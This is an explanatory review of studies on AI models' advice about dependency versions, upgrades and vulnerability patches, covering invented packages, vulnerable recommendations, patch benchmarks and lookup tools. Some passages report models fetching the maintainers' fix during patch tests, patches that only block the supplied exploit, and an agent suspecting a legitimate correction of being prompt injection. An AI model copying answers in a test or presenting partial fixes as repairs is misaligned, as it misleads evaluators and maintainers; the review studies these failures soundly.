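An invented package name is riskier because anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm and upload malware under it, a trick known as slopsquatting. A developer who follows the model's advice will then install the malware without seeing an error. In April 2026, Churilov gave five models 39,969 programming questions (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). Invented names made up between 3.6% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages each model mentioned. The other models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2.

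Those figures come from a check against the live registries in November 2026 and replace Churilov's earlier, higher ones. Among other errors, Churilov had counted some correct import names as invented packages in earlier versions of the paper. A Python package's import name can differ from its name on PyPI. For example, code imports scikit-learn as "sklearn".

Churilov also found that somebody had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. The danger is still uncommon, but a check that catches fabricated versions does not protect against it, because a malicious package has real version numbers.

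### Versions that do not work with the code

Wang and colleagues also tried to install each answer's libraries in a fresh copy of Python 3.12, then used a program to check the code against them. In the inline format, only 19.70% (MiniMax-M2.5) to 63.20% (GPT-5.4) of tasks passed both steps. Most failures happened during installation, when versions conflicted or were too old for the environment. Many older packages need the distutils module, which Python 3.12 no longer includes. On a second set of 724 tasks with ready-made tests, nine of the ten models passed fewer than 20%, mostly because the libraries did not install.

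Further experiments suggest that the versions, rather than the code, are the main cause of the failures. When DeepSeek-V3.2's inline answers to that kind of task ran under Python 3.10 instead of 3.12, the share that installed and passed the check rose from 34.19% to 90.77%. In another test, the researchers kept the code unchanged and replaced the failing versions with others up to three releases away. This fixed 17.19% to 55.00% of the installation failures they tried to repair, depending on the model.

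Developers look again at a version that fails to install, so the vulnerable versions that go unnoticed are those that install cleanly. GPT-5.4's answers worked most often, but it also had the largest share of tasks (26.30%) where the answer passed the check and contained a vulnerable version. MiniMax-M2.5's share was only 7.60% because so few of its answers passed. If models become better at choosing compatible versions but no better at choosing safe ones, more vulnerable versions will end up in use.

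### Endor Labs' figures

Plate and Compagna (2025) reported worse results in *State of Dependency Management 2025*, published by the security company Endor Labs. They found that only one in five versions recommended by AI coding assistants was safe, meaning that it existed and had no known vulnerability, while 49% were vulnerable and 34% did not exist. The recommendations covered packages from PyPI, npm, Maven and NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, Endor Labs ran the coding tool Cursor with three leading models, with and without outside tools.

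Both main percentages are the worst results in a range. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *80% of AI-Suggested Dependencies Contain Risks* gives a vulnerable share of 44% to 49%, depending on the model, and Resilient Cyber gives 15.5% to 33.7% for the share that did not exist. Endor Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells software for checking dependencies. Its report recommends connecting security tools to AI agents, which it says raised the safe share from about 20% to 57%. The numbers may still be right, but they are hard to check because the report's public summary omits the names of the models and the number of versions tested.

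PinTrace suggests a better record than Endor Labs found, at least for Python and newer models. GPT-5.4 wrote 2,272 inline versions, of which 198 were not on PyPI and between 712 and 827 had a known CVE. The remaining 55% to 60% were safe by Endor Labs' definition, even though PinTrace's tasks used only libraries with a history of vulnerabilities. Endor Labs also covered three other registries and tested older models, which may explain the gap. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale*, from another company that sells such tools, covers direct requests for upgrades instead.

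### Choices in real projects

Coding agents, which work inside an existing project and can often run commands, choose vulnerable versions far less often than either study suggests. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined pull requests (proposed code changes) in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. Agents added or updated 37,574 dependencies, and 2.46% of the versions they chose had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64% of the 40,110 versions humans chose. A patched version was available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices.

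These rates are not directly comparable with PinTrace's. Singla and colleagues included packages with no recorded vulnerabilities and counted only flaws that were public on the day of the pull request, while PinTrace checked every answer against vulnerability data from February 2026. An agent may also have a package manager that picks the current release, while a model that has to write a version number in a comment must rely on memory. The gap between agents and humans is also uncertain, because the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

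The pull requests also cast doubt on PinTrace's finding that safe alternatives nearly always require a new major version. Of the vulnerable versions that agents chose, 58% had a fix within the same major version and 37% needed a major upgrade. Only 13% of the vulnerable versions that humans chose needed a major upgrade. The two studies define a safe alternative differently, since PinTrace counted only releases with no known CVE, but their results differ greatly.

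Agents working on existing projects also rarely have to choose a version for a new library. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that agents added a new dependency in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests. When they did, they specified a version 75.0% of the time. PinTrace is therefore most relevant to people who start a new program in a chat window and copy the versions from the answer.

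## Whether upgrade and repair advice removes the vulnerability

Sonatype, which runs the Java registry Maven Central and sells software for managing dependencies, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 which version to move to for each of 36,870 installed packages. According to the company's 2026 *State of the Software Supply Chain Report*, 27.76% of the recommended versions did not exist. When Sonatype extended the test to newer models, those models recommended far fewer nonexistent versions but advised keeping the installed version about twice as often.

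When an assistant recommends an upgrade, the recommended version must exist, lack the known vulnerabilities of the installed one, add no worse ones, and work with the rest of the user's program. A package registry lookup shows within seconds whether the version exists. Comparing the vulnerabilities of the two versions requires current vulnerability records, and checking compatibility usually means building and testing the program. These requirements can conflict, because the release with the fewest known flaws may be a new major version that breaks the user's code. Advice to stay on the installed version can also be good if that version has no known flaws.

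### Fewer invented versions, more advice to stay

Sonatype's extended test covered seven models released between February 2025 and February 2026. It used about 37,000 package-version pairs from business applications that Sonatype had scanned between June and August 2025. Each model received a package name and the installed version, and had to return a target version, a confidence level and a reason. It answered from memory, and the question didn't mention any vulnerability. Sonatype checked the roughly 258,000 answers against its registry data and its vulnerability data from February 2026.

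The table gives Sonatype's approximate rates for earlier models (such as Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5) and the newest ones (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2). The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two rows.

| Recommendation | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| A version that does not exist | 25% | 6% at best |
| No change | 17% | 33% |
| A different version that exists | 58% | 61% at best |

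Sonatype's figures suggest that the newest models both learned more about which versions exist and became more cautious, although Sonatype concludes that they only became more cautious. In the best case, the share of invented versions fell by about 19 percentage points, while no-change recommendations rose by 16. Even if every additional no-change recommendation had replaced an invented version, about 3 points of the improvement would remain unexplained. Among the answers that named a new version, the invented share fell from about 30% (25 out of 83) to 9% (6 out of 67). A model that recommends the installed version in cases where it would otherwise have invented one can also at least partly detect gaps in its knowledge.

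Recommending no change is a poor way to decline, because a user who reads "stay on 3.1.1" will take it as a judgment about that version. The response format required a target version, so a model without information about releases after its training could do little except repeat the installed version and lower its confidence.

Sonatype prompted the models to explain why they recommended keeping the installed version. According to the explanations, some packages had published nothing new for months or years, which is a good reason not to change versions. Others had been discontinued in favor of a differently named package. In the remaining cases, the package was obscure, it released new versions too often for the model's training data to stay current, or the installed version was so recent that the model couldn't determine whether a newer one existed. These are reasons to check the registry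 instead. One of the recent versions was Flask 3.1.1, which has the same low-severity flaw as 3.1.2. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused the recommendations, but they show that the same recommendation can cover several different situations.

### A harmful no-change recommendation and a harmful upgrade

The most serious case of advice not to upgrade in Sonatype's tables concerns Next.js, a framework for building websites. CVE-2025-55182 lets an attacker without an account run code on the server by sending it a crafted web request. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 all advised users of affected versions between 15.3 and 15.5 to keep their current version, which would have left their servers open to this attack.

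Old training data explains this failure. The flaw became public on December 3, 2025, and Wang and colleagues list training cutoffs from January to August 2025 for slightly later models from the same three companies, so the flaw could not have been in the four models' training data. The applications in Sonatype's sample also date from before the disclosure, when there was no published reason to call those versions vulnerable. Sonatype's preferred fix was 16.1.5, a new major version, so some users would probably have had to change their code as well.

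An upgrade can also increase the number of serious vulnerabilities. For vLLM, a program that runs language models on a server, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro recommended moving from version 0.4.0 to 0.6.3. That version exists, so a registry check would have passed it. But Sonatype counted 16 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in it, compared with 5 in 0.4.0. Sonatype's own choice was 0.17.0. Some of the 16 may have become public after the models' training cutoffs. The models' choice of such an old release also resembles the preference for older versions that Wang and colleagues found in generated code.

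Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 recommended upgrading Spring, a widely used Java framework, from 5.3.31 to 5.3.39, which still contains CVE-2016-1000027. The training cutoff doesn't explain this advice, because the flaw had been public for years. Sonatype recommended 6.2.12. The models' answer is easier to defend than the one for vLLM, because a later release on the same branch is less likely to break the program. However, a user upgrading for security reasons would need to know that the flaw remains and that removing it means moving to a new major version.

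### How much the no-change recommendations cost

Most no-change recommendations were harmless, because 93% to 95% of them were for components with no known vulnerability. If a model recommends no change for a third of 37,000 components, roughly 600 to 850 of those are vulnerable, and for each one the model either gave bad advice or had no better version to recommend.

In Sonatype's comparison of two models, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended no change for 603 components with a critical or high-severity flaw (about 1.6% of all components tested), and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 536 (about 1.4%). Both models recommended no change for 356 of these components, so asking a second model would often have produced the same bad advice.

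The most cautious models left 800 to 900 severe vulnerabilities in place by recommending no change, nearly double the number for earlier models. They also made nearly twice as many no-change recommendations, so each was about as risky as before. Sonatype presents the extra vulnerabilities as the hidden drawback of inventing fewer versions, but an invented version doesn't remove a vulnerability either. When Sonatype counts the results of all recommendations together, it therefore assumes that a user given an invented version still has the old one.

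The newer models did better on that combined count. Applying all of Claude Sonnet 3.7's recommendations left about 5,300 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, while applying all of Claude Opus 4.6's left about 4,100, or 23% fewer. The total would have fallen further if the models had recommended a safe upgrade in more of the cases where they advised no change, but the extra caution did not make their advice worse overall.

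A later Sonatype chart, described in almost the same words, shows between 10,830 and 14,325 severe vulnerabilities remaining, which doesn't match the earlier totals. GPT-5 is the best model in the later chart, while the three newest models are the best in the earlier one. The two charts may count repeated vulnerabilities differently, but Sonatype doesn't explain the discrepancy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 comes last in both, which gives some support to the idea that models have improved since early 2025. The exact totals are not reliable enough to quote as the number of flaws a model leaves behind.

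### Comparisons with the vendor's own choices

Sonatype also measured how often models chose the same version as its own software. Agreement rose from 6% to about 10%, and no model exceeded 11%. Agreement with a vendor doesn't measure accuracy, although Sonatype treats these results as evidence that models choose badly. If a package has three releases without known flaws and Sonatype selects the newest, a model that recommends either of the others counts as disagreeing even though its advice is good. Sonatype's software also offers different strategies, including one that avoids breaking changes and one that accepts them, which can lead to different versions.

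The comparison of security scores has a similar problem. Sonatype scores each application from 0 to 100, based on the severity of its worst vulnerability and how many distinct types it has. In the three registries with enough data, the newest models improved the average score by 24% to 68%, compared with 269% to 309% for Sonatype's "Hybrid" strategy. This strategy selects versions partly by Sonatype's own scores, so it should do well in this comparison. Percentages also exaggerate changes from a low starting point. Since the scale stops at 100, an application can improve by 300% only if it starts at 25 or below. The comparison also left out components that already had a perfect score.

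These choices suit Sonatype because it sells the remedy. The web version of its study ends with an offer to try the product, Sonatype Guide, which the company also used in a small-model experiment. The rate of invented versions is less likely to reflect this commercial interest because a version is either in the registry or not. The rate is also in line with the 14% in PinTrace.

Sonatype did not build the applications with the recommended versions, so its study cannot show how often an upgrade would have worked. This is a large omission, given how many of the PinTrace answers failed to install. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of upgrade advice from the leading models of late 2026.

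### Invented mitigations for secure hardware

Security advice that doesn't name a package version can't be checked against a package registry. *Red-Teaming Claude Opus and ChatGPT-based Security Advisors for Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 on advice of this kind. A trusted execution environment, such as Intel SGX or Arm TrustZone, is a protected part of a processor that is meant to keep data safe even if an attacker controls the operating system.

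Promptfoo's *TEE Advisor Hallucination*, an entry in a catalogue of AI weaknesses, describes one prompt that asked for a short checklist to protect an SGX service against leaks through the processor's internal workings and faults that an attacker deliberately causes. The flawed answers included nonexistent SGX settings and made-up patches for CVEs, and left out important limits of the hardware. An administrator might spend hours looking for one of these settings, or wrongly assume that a supplier had already installed one of the patches.

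Another prompt was about remote attestation, in which a protected environment proves to another computer which code it is running. The user asked whether this also proves that secrets are safe on a processor with a flaw such as Foreshadow, which leaks data from SGX. It does not, because the right code can run on a leaky processor. The flawed answers said the secrets were safe. Foreshadow became public in 2018, so this error has little to do with recent events. As in the 2023 mitigation test, it could give users a false sense of safety.

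Promptfoo does not report how often these errors occurred, so its examples show that two strong models of early 2026 could invent mitigations, but not how likely a user was to receive an invented one. The prompts were also part of a deliberate search for failures, and ordinary questions might cause fewer.

### Writing a patch instead of naming a release

People can also ask an assistant to write the fix itself, which they need when no fixed release exists yet or when they maintain their own modified copy of a program. Naming a fixed release requires recalling or looking up a fact, and the maintainers have already written and tested the code in that release. To write a patch, a model has to find the fault in the source code and correct it, which it may manage even for a flaw it has no prior information about.

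The most disputed test of this ability came from the password manager company 1Password in August 2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious vulnerabilities made public between March 26 and May 12, 2026. These included a Linux flaw called Copy Fail and flaws in Chrome, the mail server Exim and Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers chose recent flaws so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. They also chose only flaws that the maintainers had fixed with complicated changes to several files, functions or paths through the code.

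1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested each model under three conditions: a single attempt, repeated attempts with feedback from a checking program, and free exploration. The researchers combined these with nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the flaw, and ran each combination 20 times. This produced 540 patches per model for each vulnerability and 6,480 in total. The results cover 6,080 of these, because the researchers excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked for the maintainers' patch.

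| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behavior | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* reported a success rate of 47%, which seems to be roughly the sum of the first two rows. That is a reasonable measure of how often the flaw was removed, but not of how many patches a maintainer could accept, because the second row includes patches that reject valid input along with the attack.

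Somewhat more than a third of the apparent fixes, the weakest ones, blocked one route to the flaw without removing it. In Spring AI, for example, text from a user could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often disabled certain characters in the text. An attacker may find another way to write the same instruction, so a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one.

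### The dispute over 1Password's figures

Trail of Bits, a security company, replied in September with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Trail of Bits found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests. 1Password's study also used the default reasoning settings rather than the highest available. After excluding cases in which the model appeared to have used the maintainers' fix, Trail of Bits calculated that 86% of the patches (2,634 of 3,067) blocked the exploit supplied with the task.

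Both percentages can be correct because they measure different things. The 86% is the share of patches that stopped one known attack, including patches that left another route open or broke something else. Trail of Bits itself says that blocking an exploit is not a full repair. The 26.0% is the share of patches that graders judged to have closed every known route without wrongly changing the program. The two calculations also cover different numbers of patches, so the gap between them isn't simply the share of incomplete repairs.

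The objection to the prompts has some merit. Developers may well give an assistant wrong information, so testing this is useful, but the average depends on how many such prompts the researchers include. According to 1Password, the rate of complete repairs was 31% when the guidance was correct and 15% when it was wrong. Even with correct guidance, then, most attempts did not produce a complete repair, at least with these settings. However, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post about the original paper, quotes 65.0% for correct guidance and 15.2% for wrong guidance. 1Password's account has changed since then, and the reason for the difference between 65.0% and 31% is unclear.

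The grading is a more basic weakness, because the two models that wrote the patches also graded them, each judging its own work and the other's. When the researchers reviewed patches themselves, they agreed with the automatic grade only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin, which cites the paper. For Copy Fail, the graders used the maintainers' first fix as their model answer, but that fix contained an off-by-one error, in which a program counts one step too many or too few. Of 783 patches, 248 repeated the error, and the graders caught it in only 24 of those.

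In Chrome, about 40% of the patches that took the right general approach moved the flaw to another part of the code instead of removing it, and the graders passed many of these. Such grading errors make the 26.0% figure too high, while misleading prompts make it too low as an estimate for a well-instructed assistant. The published figures don't show which effect is larger. Human patches can also be faulty, as the Copy Fail example shows. The study did not measure how often experienced developers would have repaired the same six flaws at the first attempt.

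Several participants had an interest in the outcome. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) points out that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a project to repair open-source software with AI. The 1Password paper had criticized two of the project's patches. Trail of Bits was also the previous employer of the paper's three authors, and Hussain had worked there too. She criticizes the paper for overlooking most of the earlier academic research.

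### Other tests of AI-written patches

Academic tests also find that AI agents often stop an attack without repairing the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The top three stopped the crash from the original attack input in more than 97% of cases. When the researchers tried further attack inputs, the rate fell to between 75% and 82%. It fell to about half of cases when they also ran the project's tests and checked that the program still handled harmless input as a correctly repaired copy would. Wheeler reports that the best agent solved 59% of the tasks and that 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

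A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a repair can stop a crash without removing the vulnerability. mruby's compiler translates a program into instructions, and its interpreter runs them. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list. Because of a wrong number in the code, it sometimes failed to do so, and the interpreter then read an ordinary value as if it were a list. The developers corrected the condition for packing. An AI agent instead added a check where the program had crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but a similar call elsewhere could still trigger the flaw, and some programs that didn't crash would silently produce wrong results.

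The agents may have focused on such places because the crash report lists them. In an older set of 300 tasks, 81% of the patches by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function listed in the report. The figure was still 64% for the 92 tasks in which the developers had repaired the flaw elsewhere. Shen and colleagues built *PatchBench* from flaws of this harder kind, so its success rate of about half would underestimate how well agents repair flaws that need only a simple correction in a listed function.

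*PatchBench* is also designed to keep agents from relying on memory. It moves old flaws into newer versions of the programs and alters the surrounding code. In the older tasks, about a quarter of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' own. Some of these may have been the obvious repair, but a model that saw the fix in training has an advantage it would lack with a new flaw.

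Researchers at Northwestern University checked AI patches for 112 flaws from 84 projects against the tests that the maintainers had added with their own fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that the newest Claude model in the study, Opus 4.7, stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61% of the flaws. The paper behind the article, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), notes that these tests can also be incomplete or too narrow. In one case, a correct repair counted as a failure because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' test file.

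| Patches tested | Model or agents | Stopped the supplied attack or crash | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Top three of 11 agents | More than 97% | About half |
| Northwestern University | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 90% | About 61% |
| 1Password | ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 86%, as counted by Trail of Bits | 26.0%, as counted by 1Password |

The Northwestern study supports part of Trail of Bits' reply, because the model's success rate on the C and C++ flaws rose by 20 percentage points when the researchers gave it instructions for building and testing the program. The study also found that agents copied existing answers. One with web access fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four actions. Looking up the fix is sensible for a developer with a broken program, but it spoils a test of whether a model can write the repair itself.

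Success rates for AI-written patches have risen quickly. In a 2025 test with 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US competition for automatic repair tools, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote correct patches for 33. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the best agents of early 2026 managed about 45. But people who only use the software rarely need an AI to write a patch. Maintainers had already published fixes for all six flaws in the 1Password study, so most users needed to know which release contained them.

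## How much looking up current records helps

An assistant that can look up current records may still give an outdated answer if it skips a step of the lookup or gets one wrong. In a November 2026 test, Claude Opus 5.5 could consult package registries but ruled out the newest release in 29% of runs. When a separate program that checked every version rejected an outdated one, the model switched to the newest release 93% of the time.

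### The steps of a lookup

To tell a user whether log4j-core 2.12.4 contains CVE-2021-44228, an assistant has to recognize that it needs current records, search for the exact identifier, choose a source such as OSV or Apache's security page, and read the affected range for the right branch. The Java 7 branch is affected from 2.4 up to but not including 2.12.2, so 2.12.4 doesn't contain this flaw. The answer should name the record and the date. Someone who was told that the fixed version was 2.15.0 as of December 11, 2021 could see a week later that the answer needed checking.

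| Step | Errors it can remove | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize the need for a lookup | Missing warnings | Every error of memory, if the assistant skips the lookup |
| Form the query | Invented identifiers, because an exact search finds no record | A description of the wrong flaw, if the search accepts near matches |
| Choose the source | Fabricated versions and answers that were once right | Old copies of a record, and mistakes in the record itself |
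| Read the affected range | Real but vulnerable versions | The fixed release of another branch |
| Compare the versions | Wrong verdicts on the installed version | Linux packages with a new fix under an old version number |
| Report the answer with its date | None directly | An answer that has since changed, though the user can see its age |

### Whether coding agents check on their own

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to two coding agents: Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They built each task around a heavily downloaded package, but the prompts asked only for a feature, without mentioning a dependency. Each agent did every task three times. They counted a run as stale if the agent's choice ruled out the newest release as of October 2, 2026. The table leaves out runs in which the agent did not use the expected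 package.

| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5, stale runs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, stale runs |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The agents did well where a package manager could choose the version, because commands such as "npm install" fetch the newest release. GitHub Actions, a system of reusable steps for building and testing software, has no such command. Both agents wrote the steps' version numbers from memory, for example version 4 for a step whose newest release was 7.0.1. Excluding GitHub Actions, the share of outdated versions falls to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

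Much of the difference between the two models comes from how often they checked the registry. In the Maven tasks, Opus did so before writing the file in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek in 14. Looking up a package did not always lead to the newest version. DeepSeek twice used a search service with an outdated index, which listed old releases of two Java packages as the newest. In another run it found that the newest MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first release under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability". Some of the old versions were sensible choices, such as an early release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7.

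An outdated version is not necessarily vulnerable, as Log4j's older branches showed, and Sharma and colleagues did not check for CVEs. Their results are therefore better evidence of how often agents consult current data than of how often they introduce vulnerabilities.

Sharma and colleagues built YUL, a program that makes the check compulsory. It stops the agent from saving a file that excludes the newest release, and replies with the version to use. With YUL, Opus ended on the newest release in 39 of 42 stale runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. DeepSeek failed twice because it treated a release newer than its training data as nonexistent and the correction as a possible prompt injection, meaning text that an attacker has planted to misdirect the model.

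DeepSeek voiced this suspicion in 11 runs but usually accepted the correction in the end, sometimes after checking it against an official source. Opus never voiced it. Claude Code labels such messages as coming from a check the user installed, and its built-in instructions tell the model to treat them as the user's own words. OpenCode returned the same text as an error message without identifying its source. Because attackers do plant false instructions, an agent needs a way to tell where a correction comes from before it can safely trust it over its own memory.

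### Finding the right record

Web search can return the wrong record for a CVE number, whereas an exact search should return one record or nothing. When Fayyazi and colleagues asked ChatGPT with web search about identifiers that did not exist, such as CVE-2027-30066, it often retrieved records from other years that ended in the same digits. They do not report a rate. This is dangerous because the models they tested relied on a wrong record about as much as on the right one.

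Many lookup systems convert stored documents and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then fetch the documents closest to the question. This works poorly for CVE numbers, because they have no meaning and neighboring numbers often belong to similar flaws. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of search in *Tug-of-War within A Decade* by asking models how CVE records had changed. The search found almost none of the facts GPT-4o mini needed, and the model scored 0.28 out of 1 for correctness, slightly below its 0.32 from memory.

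The researchers then kept each record whole and gave most of the weight to a keyword search, which can match the identifier itself. GPT-4o mini's correctness rose to 0.83. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper's introduction reports a smaller improvement for the full system, from 0.49 to 0.76, than its results table does. GPT-4o mini is also an old model, but a newer one would be no better off if the search returned the wrong records. A tool that takes the identifier and returns only the matching record avoids that problem.

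A wider search can also bring in irrelevant material. *QLCoder* (2025) describes a tool that uses Claude Code to write vulnerability checks. The tool gives the agent stored NVD entries instead of free web search, partly because the agent had searched for things unrelated to the CVE. Stored copies go out of date, though. Zhou and colleagues count more than 30,000 changed records among the roughly 200,000 vulnerabilities of the past decade.

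### An early system that cited its sources

*ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reads the NVD page for a CVE, the pages it links to, and the entry for that type of weakness in a public catalog called CWE. Its model summarizes these sources and explains how an attack works and how to prevent it. The model then compares its answer with the sources and quotes the passages that support or contradict it, so a user can check a claim without repeating the search.

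They tested it with GPT-4o mini on 482 critical CVEs from the first seven months of 2024, all newer than the model's training data. The table shows how many answers passed when the model itself checked them against the NVD and CWE.

| Material given to the model | How the attack works | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 6% |
| Passages from the NVD | 99% | 29% |
| Passages from the NVD and CWE | 99% | 54% |
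| Passages from the NVD, CWE and linked pages | 98% | 47% |
| Summaries of the NVD, CWE and linked pages | 99% | 79% |

An NVD entry nearly always had enough information to explain the attack, but seldom enough to explain the remedy. Adding the linked pages made the advice worse, probably because the extra text crowded out the relevant parts, unless the model summarized the pages first. In a second round, which also used the linked pages for checking, the system scored 95% on attacks and 80% on prevention. Adding a commercial vulnerability database from Aqua raised those scores to 99% and 97%.

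These percentages overstate how useful the advice was. GPT-4o mini graded its own answers, and an answer passed if the collected text supported it. The researchers used Aqua's text for both answering and grading, so some of the last improvement may only show that the answers agreed with Aqua. CWE's advice also applies to a whole type of weakness, so it may help a programmer avoid the mistake, but it cannot identify which release an administrator should install.

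### Comparing the versions

A model can still misread the right record after finding it. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of AI models on simulated attacks, describes a flaw in versions 5.0.0 to 5.0.23 of ThinkPHP, a framework for building websites. Models wrongly placed version 5.0.20 outside that range when the prompt expressed it with "less than or equal to" signs, but got it right when the prompt said "versions 5.0.0 through 5.0.23". This is a single example with no error rate, but it is a good reason to have an ordinary program compare the versions, as OSV's search by package and version already does.

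Web search has not made models reliable about which update or version fixes a vulnerability. In 2023, Bing gave the right update for 21 of 72 CVEs. The five models tested in *OmniVul* still did poorly on patched versions when the prompt included search results. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of the leading assistants of late 2026.

### Telling models to be careful, or giving them a safe version

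Wang and colleagues reran the PinTrace tasks with different prompts to test whether models chose vulnerable versions because they hadn't been told to avoid them or because they lacked the information to do so. One prompt told the models to avoid versions with known CVEs. Another listed a version to use for each library in the task. The researchers used OSV and PyPI to select the newest release without a known CVE or, if there was none, the release with the fewest. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one vulnerable version.

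| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid CVEs | Given a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.20% | 44.00% | 10.90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.50% | 54.80% | 15.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.70% | 51.90% | 15.80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.00% | 54.60% | 25.00% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55.70% | 54.90% | 22.30% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.40% | 49.40% | 15.80% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.70% | 50.80% | 17.00% |
| Qwen3-30B | 36.70% | 36.80% | 23.00% |
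| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.10% | 50.20% | 19.10% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 51.70% | 49.90% | 27.60% |

The warning lowered exposure by at most 2.2 percentage points and raised it for four models. Each model answered each task only once per prompt, so differences of a point or two could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rise of 4.3 points is harder to attribute to chance, and Wang and colleagues do not explain it. The warning did affect Claude's answers. On the second set of tasks, the share that installed and passed the compatibility check rose from 16.16% to 37.98%. Claude may have chosen newer versions, or it may have left out more version numbers, which the researchers filled in with the latest release on their list. Either change could make the code easier to install without making it safer.

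Supplying a version cut exposure by more than half for eight of the ten models. It also reduced installation problems. On the second set of tasks, 78.57% to 92.22% of answers installed and passed the check, compared with 15.88% to 77.35% without a supplied version. Adding descriptions of each library's functions to the prompt made little further difference to either result.

Some exposure remained because, in the study's data, every release of 8.67% of the libraries had a known CVE. Flask was probably one of these libraries, because the study's list of releases seems to have lacked the fixed version, 3.1.3. A more current list would have included a version of Flask with no known CVE.

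The models also seem to have added libraries that were not on the list and chosen versions for those from memory. Wang and colleagues infer this because 9.98% to 22.17% of the library versions were still vulnerable, and most models' rates were well above 8.67%. The inference is plausible but not certain, because the 8.67% appears to count each library once, while the other figures count every use. One popular library without a clean release could therefore also explain part of the gap.

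The researchers did the lookup themselves and knew which libraries each task needed. An assistant working alone would have to do the lookup unprompted, use the right package name and check any library it added later. The models would therefore probably do worse if they had to find the information themselves.

### Sonatype's experiment with a small model

Sonatype tested whether a cheap model with a lookup tool could beat expensive models without one. It gave GPT-5 Nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, access to Guide, Sonatype's own commercial product. For each package, the tool returns a ranked list of possible upgrades, with each one's vulnerability count and risk of breaking existing code. Nano could call the tool or answer without it.

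On 397 deliberately difficult components, Nano fabricated 88.9% of the versions without the tool and 6.8% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 fabricated 32.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 35.8%, both without a tool. Sonatype's chart labels the Claude model as Opus 4.5, but the text and the comparisons in the method section use 4.6. Nano with the tool left 19 fewer critical and 38 fewer high-severity vulnerabilities than Opus, although Sonatype does not give the totals.

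The sample makes all the models look worse than they normally are. Sonatype included about 220 components because Nano had fabricated versions for them, about 160 because several larger models had done so, and about 160 because they had severe vulnerabilities. Some components belonged to more than one group. Over half the sample came from Nano's earlier failures, so Nano was almost certain to fail very often without the tool. On the full set of 37,000 components, the best model fabricated versions only about 6% of the time.

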